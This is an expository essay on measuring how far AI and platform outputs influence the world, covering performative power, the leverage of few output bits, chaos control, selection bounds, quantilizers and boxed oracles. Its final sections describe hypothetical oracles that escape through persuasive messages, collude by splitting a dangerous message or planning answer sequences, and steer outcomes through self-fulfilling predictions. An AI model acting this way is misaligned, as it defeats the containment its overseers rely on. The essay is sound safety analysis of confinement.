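Bond and colleagues checked turnout against public records for 6.3 million users. They estimated that the message with faces directly raised turnout by 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. They also estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. This is much less than 0.39% of 60 million because it leaves out people whose names and birth dates did not match a voting record.

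The message also affected people through their friends. For each close friend who was assigned the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Users had about ten close friends on average, with closeness judged by how often two friends interacted on the site. Adding up these effects gives about 280,000 further votes, nearly five times as many as the direct effect. Facebook friends who were not close had no detectable influence on voting.

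This indirect effect matters for measuring performative power because Hardt and colleagues scale up from individuals to a population by assuming that people don't influence one another. The assumption is reasonable for search results, since people rarely see each other's clicks, but for voting it would miss most of the effect. About 98% of users saw the message with faces, so most people in the group with no message had friends who had seen it. Comparing the two groups therefore shows the effect of one more person seeing the message, while P depends on the effect of everyone seeing it.

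*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The direct effect was smaller, an estimated increase of 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), and could not be distinguished from chance without adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. The study again found an effect on close friends, and estimated about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 indirect ones. The direct effect may have been smaller partly because the estimate included people who did not log in that day.

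The choice among three versions of the page carries at most 1.6 bits, but the messages contained much more information because Facebook picked the faces from each user's own friends. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout, so an auditor who counted only the choice of version would have missed the personal data that apparently made the message work.

### AI answers in search and chat

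Since 2024, Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with many of its search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used another browser extension to test the summaries' effect. They randomly assigned 1,065 Americans to see Google's normal page, the same page without the summaries, or Google's conversational AI Mode.

About 42% of searches triggered a summary. In these, people clicked ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 times, or 38% less, when it did not. Agarwal and Sen later revised that figure to 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike in searches that did not trigger a summary, as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference. The study is about lost traffic to publishers, but its result also gives a lower bound on performative power. Google's choice to show or hide a summary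 changes clicks by at least 0.23 per affected search, or about 0.1 per search overall.

The summaries reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. But Agarwal and Sen did not randomise the position, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of questions for which summaries appear there. In a later survey, over 95% of participants in the first two groups had not noticed a change to their search pages or were unsure. Users without the summaries found searching just as easy as users with them. An auditor who relied on users' complaints would therefore have missed the effect.

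Many participants assigned to AI Mode dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around it. This makes the results for AI Mode unreliable, but illustrates how having alternatives limits a firm's power to steer people.

Studies that only observe users give weaker evidence. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a search result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one. The study makes no causal claim, since the questions that lead to an AI Overview may differ from those that don't. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that ChatGPT increasingly ended its answers with suggestions for what to do next, and that more users followed them. Some of those users might have asked for the same thing anyway, so the finding does not give a value for P. An experiment that randomly removed the suggestions could provide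 one.

Restricting what an assistant can recommend does not remove this kind of influence. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people searched a catalogue of several thousand events. The AI could draw only on the catalogue, but users often chose one of its first suggestions without looking carefully at the rest. Such an assistant can't invent an event, but it may still have considerable influence over which events sell tickets.

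### What an average leaves out

An average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and two possible updates. One makes a weekly task take everyone a minute longer. The other gives 100 people wrong advice about their medicine, which puts each of them in hospital for ten days, or 14,400 minutes. The average loss of time is 1 minute for the first update and 0.14 minutes for the second. The assistant's performative power over people's time is the larger of these averages, 1 minute, so the hospital cases don't affect it.

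An auditor can partly correct this by calculating P separately for vulnerable groups, such as people who ask about medicines, or by using a distance that gives severe harm much more weight. The auditor can also replace the average with the largest number of people whom any action could seriously harm. Each correction requires the auditor to know in advance which groups or harms to look for.

The average also does not depend on the size of the population. A message that raises turnout by 0.39 points has the same effect on P whether it goes to a thousand people or 60 million. Between 2010 and 2012, the estimated direct effect of Facebook's message fell, but the number of votes it directly produced rose because Facebook had more users. An auditor should therefore report the number of people affected with P.

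The result depends heavily on which outcome the investigator measures. Adding friends' faces to Facebook's message raised the share of people who pressed "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points, over five times its effect on actual voting. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is not the same as harm, and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. In their example of a video platform, an investigator concerned about creators could measure the burden of changing their videos, while one concerned about viewers would need a distance that reflects harm to viewers.

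An investigator may measure an outcome accurately but choose the wrong one. Suppose two candidates have equal numbers of supporters, and a platform can raise turnout by 0.4 points among anyone who sees its message. If everybody sees it, turnout rises by 0.4 points and the candidates stay level. Showing it only to one candidate's supporters raises overall turnout by just 0.2 points, but could decide a close election like Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. An investigator who measured only turnout would rate the targeted message as half as powerful as the one shown to everybody.

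## How a few bits come to have large effects

Choosing whether to swap two search results takes one bit, yet the swap can redirect about a fifth of all clicks. This seems surprising because it conflicts with a tempting argument:

1. A system that outputs only a few bits can select among only a few outcomes.
2. A system that can select among only a few outcomes can't change the world much.
3. Therefore, a system that outputs only a few bits can't change the world much.

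Limiting the number of bits a system outputs also limits the outcomes it can select among, because its empowerment can't exceed that number of bits. If everything else stays the same, including how every chance event turns out, a system that outputs k bits can select among at most 2ᵏ futures.

An AI system that can choose between only a few outcomes can still make large changes, because two outcomes can differ by any amount. A flooded village differs from a dry one in millions of details, and one press of a button can change them all. People probably expect otherwise because they so often change things one detail at a time. An author who rewrites a page has to choose each word, so a bigger revision takes more choices. But the author could also throw the page away, which removes every word with a single choice. Changing many details at once therefore doesn't require many bits, although choosing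 what each detail will become does.

### Switches and dials

Philosophers of biology make a similar distinction. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, recounts James Woodward's comparison of two controls on a radio. The tuning dial has many positions that bring in different stations, so it gives the listener fine control over what the radio plays. The on/off switch controls whether the radio plays at all but has little influence on which station. Woodward calls a cause *specific* if it works like the dial, and more specific the closer it comes to having a different effect for each of its states.

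The standard biological example is the production of RNA, which cells copy from their DNA. Changing the DNA sequence can produce many different RNA molecules, so DNA works like a dial. An enzyme called RNA polymerase does the copying, and changes to it mostly slow or stop production, so it works more like a switch. But stopping production altogether is a much bigger change than altering one molecule.

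*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths et al., 2015) measures Woodward's idea of specificity as the mutual information between a cause and its effect when someone sets the cause. This value depends on how likely each state of the cause is. Empowerment is the maximum value over all possible choices of those probabilities.

Three car radios from Ferreira Ruiz illustrate this. The first has 20 dial positions, each with its own station. The second has four positions, in a village with four stations. The third has 20 positions, but 12 play the same programme of songs by the band Genesis, three play the same country music, and the other five each play something different.

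| Radio | Dial positions | Different programmes | Specificity, all positions equally likely | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 1.9 bits | 2.8 bits |

If all positions are equally likely, the third radio scores slightly lower than the village radio because it plays Genesis so often. A listener who chose each of the seven programmes equally often would raise the third radio's score to 2.8 bits.

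Ferreira Ruiz argues that specificity mixes two independent properties. *Repertoire* is the number of states that the cause and the effect can have, and *connectedness* is how close the relation between them is to one-to-one. An on/off switch scores 1 bit on the measure. It has perfect connectedness but a tiny repertoire, so philosophers could call it either highly specific or barely specific.

Neither property depends on how far apart the effects are. A switch that turns on a pair of earphones and one that turns on the loudspeakers in a stadium both score 1 bit, just as the lamp and the dam have the same empowerment. A low score is therefore not evidence of a small effect, though this is not a fault in a measure of fine control.

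The philosopher David Lewis once proposed defining causation as something close to fine control. Under his definition, one event causes another if a range of slightly different versions of the first would have led to different versions of the second. *Causation, Influence, and Effluence* objects with the case of Pam, who electrocutes Vic by pressing a button. The button gives Pam no fine control over what happens to Vic, but a judge would still blame her for his death.

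### Where leverage comes from

*Leverage* is the size of an output's effects relative to the number of bits in the output. That size can come from something outside the system.

One way a few bits can have a large effect is by releasing stored energy. Suppose the reservoir above the village holds a million cubic metres of water at a height of 50 metres. The falling water releases about 5 × 10¹¹ joules, while pressing the button takes perhaps a hundredth of a joule, so the press releases about 50 trillion times the energy it uses. Energy also builds up naturally, which is why a skier can set off an avalanche.

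A few bits can also have a large effect when machines make copies. When a company releases a software update, its servers may send the same file to a hundred million phones. The copies contain no new information, so the number of bits the company has chosen stays the same while the effect grows with the number of phones. The effect grows faster if the copies also make copies. A program that doubles in number every day goes from one copy to more than a billion in 30 days.

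A small signal can have large effects when institutions act on it. A jury's verdict on a single charge is one bit, guilty or not guilty, and it can put someone in prison for decades. Police and prison officers act on the verdict because the law gives the jury that role, and they would ignore the same word from a passer-by. An oracle's yes or no likewise has larger effects if a bank uses it to approve loans.

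Locks provide leverage too, since a short key can give access to whatever is behind the door.

Because all this leverage comes from outside the system, engineers can reduce it without changing the system's outputs. They can keep the reservoir low, send each update to 1% of phones first, or have a person confirm every loan. They can also increase it without noticing. If the bank stops checking the oracle's answers to save time, the oracle still has two possible outputs, but each one now has a larger effect.

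### A 50-bit password

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, used a lock to test the conjecture that learning some number of bits about the world can increase a system's influence by at most that many bits. The lamp whose wiring depends on a coin toss fits this conjecture, since seeing the result adds one bit of influence.

The lock is a counterexample. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but the message is lost unless the sender also supplies the correct random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) of guessing it, so the channel's capacity is roughly 1,000,000 / 2⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. Once the sender learns the password, the capacity is a million bits.

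The same calculation works for a sender who knows part of the password:

| Password bits known | Chance of guessing the rest | Capacity, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | A billionth of a bit |
| 30 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 1 bit |
| 40 | 1 in 2¹⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 bits |
| 50 | Certain | 1,000,000 bits |

Each additional leaked bit doubles the capacity, so the first adds about a billionth of a bit of capacity and the last adds half a million bits. An auditor who saw that the first few leaked bits made almost no difference could badly underestimate the danger of further leaks.

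These figures are for a sender who gets only one attempt. With unlimited attempts, the sender would need about 2⁴⁹ guesses on average to find the password. That takes about 18 years at a million guesses a second, but less than a week at a billion. A lock that shuts down after three wrong guesses is therefore much safer than one that doesn't, even with passwords of the same length.

The sender outputs 1,000,050 bits in every row of the table, and only its knowledge changes. The lock therefore shows how much a system with a *large* action space can gain from a little information, not how a few output bits can have a large effect. An auditor who counted outputs would have allowed for a million bits from the start, and would not need to revise that limit when the password leaked.

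A system that can output only 50 bits can't send a long message, even if it knows the password. But if those 50 bits open a safe, the lock lets a short output have a large effect. Each attempt has only two possible outcomes, since the safe either opens or stays shut, but the contents could be worth any amount.

Limiting a system's knowledge and limiting its outputs are therefore separate protections. Keeping a secret from the system no longer helps once the system learns it, whereas a limit on outputs holds however much the system knows. But limiting outputs doesn't reduce the effects of each one.

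### The work of the switch's builder

One might object that this example attributes too much of the flood to the button on the dam. The people who built the dam, filled the reservoir and connected the wires made an enormous number of decisions, which reduced the village's possible futures to two. Whether to press the button is only the last decision, and it is worth one bit. On this account, large effects still take many bits, and the system in the box supplies hardly any of them.

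This is an accurate history of the flood. It also explains why most small outputs have small effects, since somebody usually has to prepare a large effect in advance. But it doesn't make the system any safer, because the builders have finished their work and the system can use the result without any of their skill. They may have meant the button for releasing water when the reservoir was too full, but it works the same way whatever the reason for pressing it, so whether the village floods now depends on who or what controls the button.

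A safety audit assesses what could happen from now on, so it has to start from the dam as it is now. The dam's history is still useful for choosing a remedy. If human decisions supplied most of the leverage, people can often remove it, for example by disconnecting a wire.

### An interest-rate decision

A central bank is a real institution with a short output and a great deal of leverage. Suppose that at each meeting it can leave its interest rate alone, or raise or cut it by a quarter or a half of a percentage point. With eight meetings a year, it can produce 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences of decisions, so its output for the whole year is

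8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 bits

A four-letter code has more possibilities than that.

Bernanke and Kuttner (2004), in *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, measured how US share prices responded to the decisions of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. They had to separate surprises from changes that investors already expected, because prices adjust to expected changes beforehand. To do so, they used futures contracts that pay out according to the average interest rate over a month. If the rate implied by these contracts moves on the day of a decision, the decision must have been partly a surprise:

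surprise = D/(D − d) × (change in the implied rate)

Here D is the number of days in the month and d is the date of the decision. A decision on the 20th of a 30-day month affects only the last third of the days in the month's average, so we multiply the change by three.

The sample covered 131 days between June 1989 and December 2002 on which the Federal Reserve held a meeting or changed its rate. On average, share prices rose about 1% on the day of a surprise quarter-point cut. For every $10 trillion of shares, that is a gain of $100 billion from a choice that carries at most 2.3 bits. Prices reacted little, if at all, to the expected part of a rate change.

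Bernanke and Kuttner found that six days had an unusually large influence on their estimate. Without them, the gain from the same surprise cut falls from about 1.2% to 0.6%. The Federal Reserve may also have made some decisions in response to news that affected shares directly. In July 1992, it unexpectedly cut its rate by half a point on the day of a bleak employment report, and shares fell slightly. But even a 0.6% gain is a large effect for so few bits.

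Three of the six days were in 2001, and the bank cut its rate by half a point on each. The cuts on January 3 and April 18 were unexpected, and shares rose by 5.3% and 4.0%. On March 20, futures traders had expected a cut of about that size, but many share traders had hoped for more, and shares fell by over 2%. The bank's output was the same each time, but shares moved in different directions because the effect depended on what investors had expected.

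These cases also show that 18.6 bits is too low for the real Federal Reserve. It made the January and April cuts between scheduled meetings, so it could choose the date as well as the size. If it could pick any of the five options on each of 250 trading days, its limit would be 580 bits a year. It also publishes statements. In May and August 1994, it raised its rate by more than investors expected, but shares rose, apparently because its statements suggested that further increases were not imminent. An auditor who wanted to limit a system to 18.6 bits a year would have to fix the dates of its actions and prohibit it from publishing statements.

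### Influence without control

Some systems amplify small disturbances even though nobody built a switch into them. In a *chaotic* system, two nearly identical starting points diverge exponentially. The best-known example is the weather, where a butterfly's wingbeat is often said to decide whether there is a storm weeks later. If so, it may seem impossible to confine any physical system.

A simple chaotic system shows what is wrong with this conclusion. The system starts with a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it at each step, dropping any whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Flipping the 30th digit changes the starting number by less than a billionth, but after 29 steps that digit is the first one, and it alone determines whether the number is at least one half.

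Suppose a person can flip the 30th digit by adding or subtracting this tiny amount. Flipping it always changes which half the number is in 29 steps later. But if the person doesn't know the digit, they can't tell whether flipping it will move the number to the upper half or the lower one. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both halves are equally likely whatever the person does. The mutual information between the choice and the result is therefore zero, as it was for the system that could not see the coin toss.

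A storm may depend on a butterfly's wingbeat, but nobody could choose a wingbeat to produce a storm without an extraordinarily accurate model of the atmosphere. The storm also depends on countless other disturbances, and the same wingbeat might have prevented it if there had been one more gust of wind elsewhere. Woodward observes in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* that people tend to regard causal claims this sensitive to circumstances as defective or unusual.

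### Steering with small nudges

With enough knowledge, however, a controller can use the same sensitivity to steer a system with tiny disturbances. Ott and Spano (1995), in *Controlling Chaos*, call this paradoxical because that sensitivity also prevents long-range prediction.

In the doubling example, suppose the target is an interval a billionth wide. Left alone, the number takes about a billion steps on average to land in it. A controller who can increase the starting number by up to a billionth can get it there in 30 steps, because 30 doublings stretch that range of starting points across the whole interval from 0 to 1. To hit the target, the controller has to choose one of about a billion nudges, which takes 30 bits. Chaos makes the nudge's effect larger, but it doesn't increase the number of outcomes that 30 bits can select.

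The controller must also measure the starting number to about 60 binary digits, because errors grow as fast as nudges do. If it measures again and corrects the number every ten steps, about 40 digits are enough each time.

*Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), by Troy Shinbrot and colleagues, developed a method for steering a chaotic physical system toward a target by making a small, carefully chosen change to something the controller can adjust. The method still works with a little noise or small errors in the model. In one simulation in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), a system that would typically have taken 10¹⁰ units of time to come close to a certain state without control took about ten with it. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992), by Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, reported the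 first confirmation of the method in a physical experiment.

### A spacecraft's route to a comet

NASA had already steered a spacecraft in this way. It launched the ISEE-3 probe in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, and the probe completed its main mission in 1981. Robert Farquhar, a NASA scientist, then proposed sending it to the comet Giacobini-Zinner.

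The probe still had 75% of its original 91 kilograms of fuel, according to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015), although Ott's *Controlling Chaos* (2006) describes it as having only a small amount left. *ICE Encounter Operations* (Fanelli and Morris, 1985) confirms that the remaining fuel was not enough to reach the comet without help.

Starting in June 1982, controllers used the Moon's gravity to redirect the probe, sending it on long loops around the Earth and Moon with 37 engine burns and five passes by the Moon. A small change in the probe's path before a close pass greatly changes its path afterwards, so controllers could choose between very different orbits with small burns at the right moments. On the last pass, in December 1983, the probe came within 120 kilometres of the lunar surface, and the Moon's gravity raised its speed from about 4,800 to 8,000 kilometres per hour. Ott attributes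 the plan's success to the chaotic motion of a spacecraft under the gravity of the Earth and Moon.

The comet's path was uncertain too. Although astronomers had observed the comet since 1900, they spent more than two months updating their estimate of its orbit before a major burn in June 1985. In early September, increased activity on the comet shifted its orbit again, so controllers changed the probe's velocity by 2.3 metres per second, about one nine-thousandth of the speed at which it would meet the comet. On September 11, according to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*, the probe passed 7,862 kilometres from the nucleus and became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet.

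If each of this journey's 37 burns took 100 bits to specify, the commands for all of them would fit in less than half a kilobyte. But choosing those bits required accurate models of the probe, the Moon and the comet.

When the probe came back towards Earth in 2014, a private team regained contact and hoped to redirect it, but the engines failed, probably because the nitrogen that pressurised the fuel tanks had run out. Without control, the probe passed the Moon on its existing course. Drew Ex Machina notes that its new orbit is too uncertain to predict exactly where it will be 17 years later.

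### How much knowledge steering takes

A controller needs a good model as well as a suitable output to steer a chaotic system towards a chosen outcome, but causing harm does not always take that much knowledge. A system that presses the dam's two buttons at random will probably open the floodgate within a few presses. A system that guesses at a 50-bit password will almost certainly fail, and one that disturbs the air at random has no way to make storms more likely. An auditor may therefore have some reason to rely on a system's ignorance in the password and weather cases, but none in the dam case.

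An AI system can also acquire a model by observation. The control method in *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) can work from measurements of a chaotic system's past behaviour instead of the equations that govern it. Flake, Sun and Lee still thought the method took considerable knowledge of the system's dynamics, so in *Exploiting Chaos to Control the Future* (1993) they used one neural network to model the system and trained another to control it. An AI system that can observe what follows its outputs may learn to steer in the same way, and could then use the leverage it already has without any new actions.

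## What a limit on output bits guarantees

A system can choose only among the outputs it has, however well it learns to steer the world. This limits how much more likely it can make any particular outcome than random outputs would, but it doesn't limit how large an output's effects can be.

### The selection bound

Suppose a system chooses one of N = 2ᵇ outputs, and H is some event, such as a disaster. Then

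P(H if the system chooses) ≤ 2ᵇ × P(H if the output is random)

where "random" means that all N outputs are equally likely.

To prove this, fix everything about the world except the output, including how people will react and how every chance event turns out. Each output then either leads to H or does not. Let n be the number of outputs that do. A random output leads to H with probability n/N. If n is 0, the system can't cause H either. If n is at least 1, the system may cause H with probability 1, but this is still at most n, which is N times the probability for a random output. The bound therefore holds in every possible situation, so it also holds on average over all of them.

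The bound holds regardless of the system's goals or intelligence. Even a system that always knew which outputs lead to H could not exceed it.

For example, suppose an oracle chooses among 1,024 answers, and a random answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm. The oracle's chance of causing that harm is then at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. It could reach this limit if, in one situation in a million, exactly one answer would cause the harm. A random answer does harm only if that situation arises and the answer happens to be the harmful one. A hostile oracle that recognised the situation would always give the harmful answer, but it could do harm only when the situation arose.

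Pressing a button at random on the dam box opens the floodgate half the time. The bound is 2 × ½ = 1, and since no probability is higher than 1, the auditor learns nothing from it.

| Outputs | Chance of harm from a random output | Upper limit on the system's chance of causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 buttons, one of which opens the floodgate | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1,024 answers, one of which always does harm | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
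| 1,024 answers | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1,048,576 answers | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 1,000 |

If even one of the N possible outputs is certain to do harm, an output chosen uniformly at random does harm with probability at least 1/N, and the bound is useless. An auditor who relies on the bound must first show that no output is reliably harmful, which means finding out what the outputs connect to.

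It would take about three billion harmless trials to be 95% confident of a figure as low as one in a billion, so the figure has to come from an argument about what the outputs could do, not from testing. The comparison also assumes that people respond to a random output as they would to the system's own. Nurses who knew that a patient's dose came from a dice roll would ignore it, so the auditor has to imagine that someone has secretly replaced the system with dice.

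### Quantilizers

Uniformly random outputs are often an odd baseline, since most random strings of letters are gibberish. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proved a more flexible version of the bound in a 2016 workshop paper. This version compares a system with any chosen source of actions, such as the things a person might do.

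Taylor's design, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. A utility function ranks the actions, and a q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-ranked action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of using the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the limit is 100 times.

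The reason is that picking from the top tenth can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was before. If P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the possible harms are. This matters because a utility function may leave out things that people care about. MIRI's example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the trading plans people might think of would cause a crash. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000, even if those plans were the most profitable.

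The selection bound is the special case in which the base distribution is uniform over 2ᵇ outputs and q is 2⁻ᵇ. The quantilizer then always picks its highest-ranked output, and its expected cost is at most 2ᵇ times that of a random output.

A company can get much the same protection as a quantilizer offers by limiting an AI system's outputs. It could collect 1,024 plans from its staff and let the system name the number of one plan. If each plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being disastrous, the chance that the list contains a disastrous plan, and so the chance that the system picks one, is at most about one in a million. The company enforces this limit itself, whereas a quantilizer has to follow its own rule of picking at random, so a safety claim about it depends on how its developers built it. One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation,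 said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose one ordinary trade in 100 loses $1 million and the rest lose nothing. The expected loss is $10,000 per trade. The limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times that, or $1 million per trade, so every trade it makes could be one of the bad ones. Traders accept the occasional loss because other trades make up for it, but a quantilizer with a badly specified utility function might select the losses without the gains.

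The limit also weakens over repeated decisions. Over two decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as the base distribution would, and over six it can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. If the harm comes from a combination of actions, a limit that looked strict for one decision may offer little protection after a few.

### An oracle with a list of allowed answers

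An oracle in an isolated box can still do harm through what it tells people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety. Armstrong later worked on designs that would also restrict the oracle's answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and could send at least one message that would eventually lead people to release it. If nothing restricts its answers, it will send such a message.

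A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

Estimating K is hard because it depends on the world outside the box. If the oracle's answer operates a floodgate, K is one bit. A short web address takes perhaps 60 bits, and a person who follows it could run a program of any length. The designers therefore have to consider everything a message could contain or point to.

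Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle's reward to be *episodic*. The reward must depend only on what happens between one question and the end of that episode, so that the oracle has no interest in later events. In their example, L is a list of companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward for naming company o could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

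where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of company o at the end of the week. With 11 companies, naming the best one earns 1, naming the sixth-best earns 0.5 and naming the worst earns 0. The operators then end the episode. If the reward covered many questions, the oracle might give a series of answers that were harmless individually but that together led to its release.

No policy can produce an answer that isn't on the list, whereas the episodic reward only removes the incentive for certain policies, and only if the oracle has the goal its designers intended. If training has left the oracle with a longer-term goal, the list still limits each answer, but nothing prevents the oracle from planning a series of answers.

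### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

Suppose a hotel uses one AI system to choose a cleaning product for the baths and another to choose one for the toilets. Each picks from a list of 32 products, all safe to use alone. One list includes bleach and the other an ammonia cleaner. These two give off a toxic gas when mixed. An inspector who tests all 64 products separately will find nothing wrong, because only one of the 1,024 possible pairs is dangerous.

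Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem with messages. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But even if every 5-bit message is safe on its own, some pairs of these messages may not be.

The risk depends on whether people can check the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. If they can, they reward the first oracle and shut it down, then start the next one. If they can't, neither oracle has been rewarded yet when people read the complete message. Each could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would get a higher reward if it led to their release. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for these oracles can be split into smaller ones whose answers people can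 verify one at a time.

The selection bound depends heavily on whether answers can do harm in combination. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions with 10 bits each, and each answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. If answers can do harm only individually, the risks add up to at most about one in 1,000. If combinations of answers can do harm, the bits add up instead, and the bound doubles with every bit. A service that answers one yes-or-no question a minute gives 30 answers in half an hour. Those answers have more than a billion possible combinations, so if a random series of 30 answers has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the bound no longer rules out an oracle that causes it every time.

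The count must include silence, which gives a yes-or-no oracle a third output, and the timing of replies if the oracle can choose it.

### Answers that make themselves true

An oracle that names the share most likely to rise may be right only because investors believed it and bought the share. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, notes that such predictions can make themselves true or false. When an oracle's answers make themselves true, it can choose an outcome by choosing one of its allowed answers.

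To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, and require that

argmax over o′ of E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax over o′ of E[R(o′)]

The left side is the answer that would earn the most, on average, if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the answer that earns the most when the oracle may speak. The two must be the same, so that announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

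Asking which of five rivers will carry the most water next week passes this test. Asking which of five weak banks will fail first probably does not, because customers may rush to withdraw their money from whichever bank the oracle names. The oracle could then name any of the five and be right, so its answer decides which bank fails even though it carries only 2.3 bits. An answer that leaves the best answer unchanged can still affect other things, so passing the test is not a complete guarantee. For example, people who hear which river will flood might block the roads as they leave.

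A reward for accuracy can make this worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that if a prediction affects the outcome, the usual ways of scoring it reward a predictor for pushing the outcome towards an extreme. Suppose an oracle has to announce the probability that a bank will fail. If it predicts 50%, customers stay fairly calm and the bank has a 50% chance of failing. If it predicts 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Both predictions are accurate, but the oracle can expect a higher score for the second.

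A common scoring rule penalizes the oracle by the squared difference between its prediction and the result, with 1 for failure and 0 for survival. For an accurate prediction q, the average penalty is q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for the calm prediction and about 0.01 for the one that causes panic, so the oracle scores better by making the bank fail, even if it has no goal concerning banks.

One remedy is to ask for predictions conditional on what people do in response. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where each can gain only what the others lose. Making the result easier to predict would then help all of them equally, so none would gain from it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes an oracle that answers with a set of values instead of a single one.

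Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes the incentive without limiting the length of the answers. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide an answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it against what happens. If people read an answer, the oracle gets no reward for it. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

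In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. After training, the network's error fell to zero only when its predictions were hidden.

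An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, the only figure that would come true once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This prediction would have been more accurate, but it would also have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual design avoids this influence by answering questions about a world that differs from the one its users live in. It also depends on the oracle pursuing the intended reward and being unable to manipulate the automatic scoring.

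### Whether a safe oracle can be useful

The selection bound applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a system chooses among 1,024 answers, it can't make a cure for a disease more than 1,024 times as likely as a random answer would make it. This supports a common objection to confinement, that a system with too little influence to do harm also has too little to be worth running. Armstrong acknowledges part of this objection in *Contest*, a 2019 competition for good questions to put to oracles. He notes that users of his two designs can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean.

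But the bound is relative to a random choice, and people can prepare the options so that a random choice is safe and the best choice is valuable. Suppose chemists have 1,024 drugs that have already passed safety trials, and one of them would cure a certain disease. A random choice has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, while a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could find it every time with 10 bits. The oracle doesn't have to describe how to make the drug, because the chemists already know.

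In Armstrong's example, an oracle chooses which of a million research projects to fund, a choice that takes about 20 bits. The funders back the oracle's choice and also fund a team picked at random for comparison. After a year, they reward the oracle if they judge that its team did better.

One reader of *Contest* pointed out that even this could go wrong if a hostile AI were about to emerge somewhere else and would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over. If one option on the list would stop that AI, the oracle has a reason to steer people towards another, even though nothing on the list is harmful in itself. An auditor therefore has to judge each answer by what would happen if people followed it, including what they would then fail to do.

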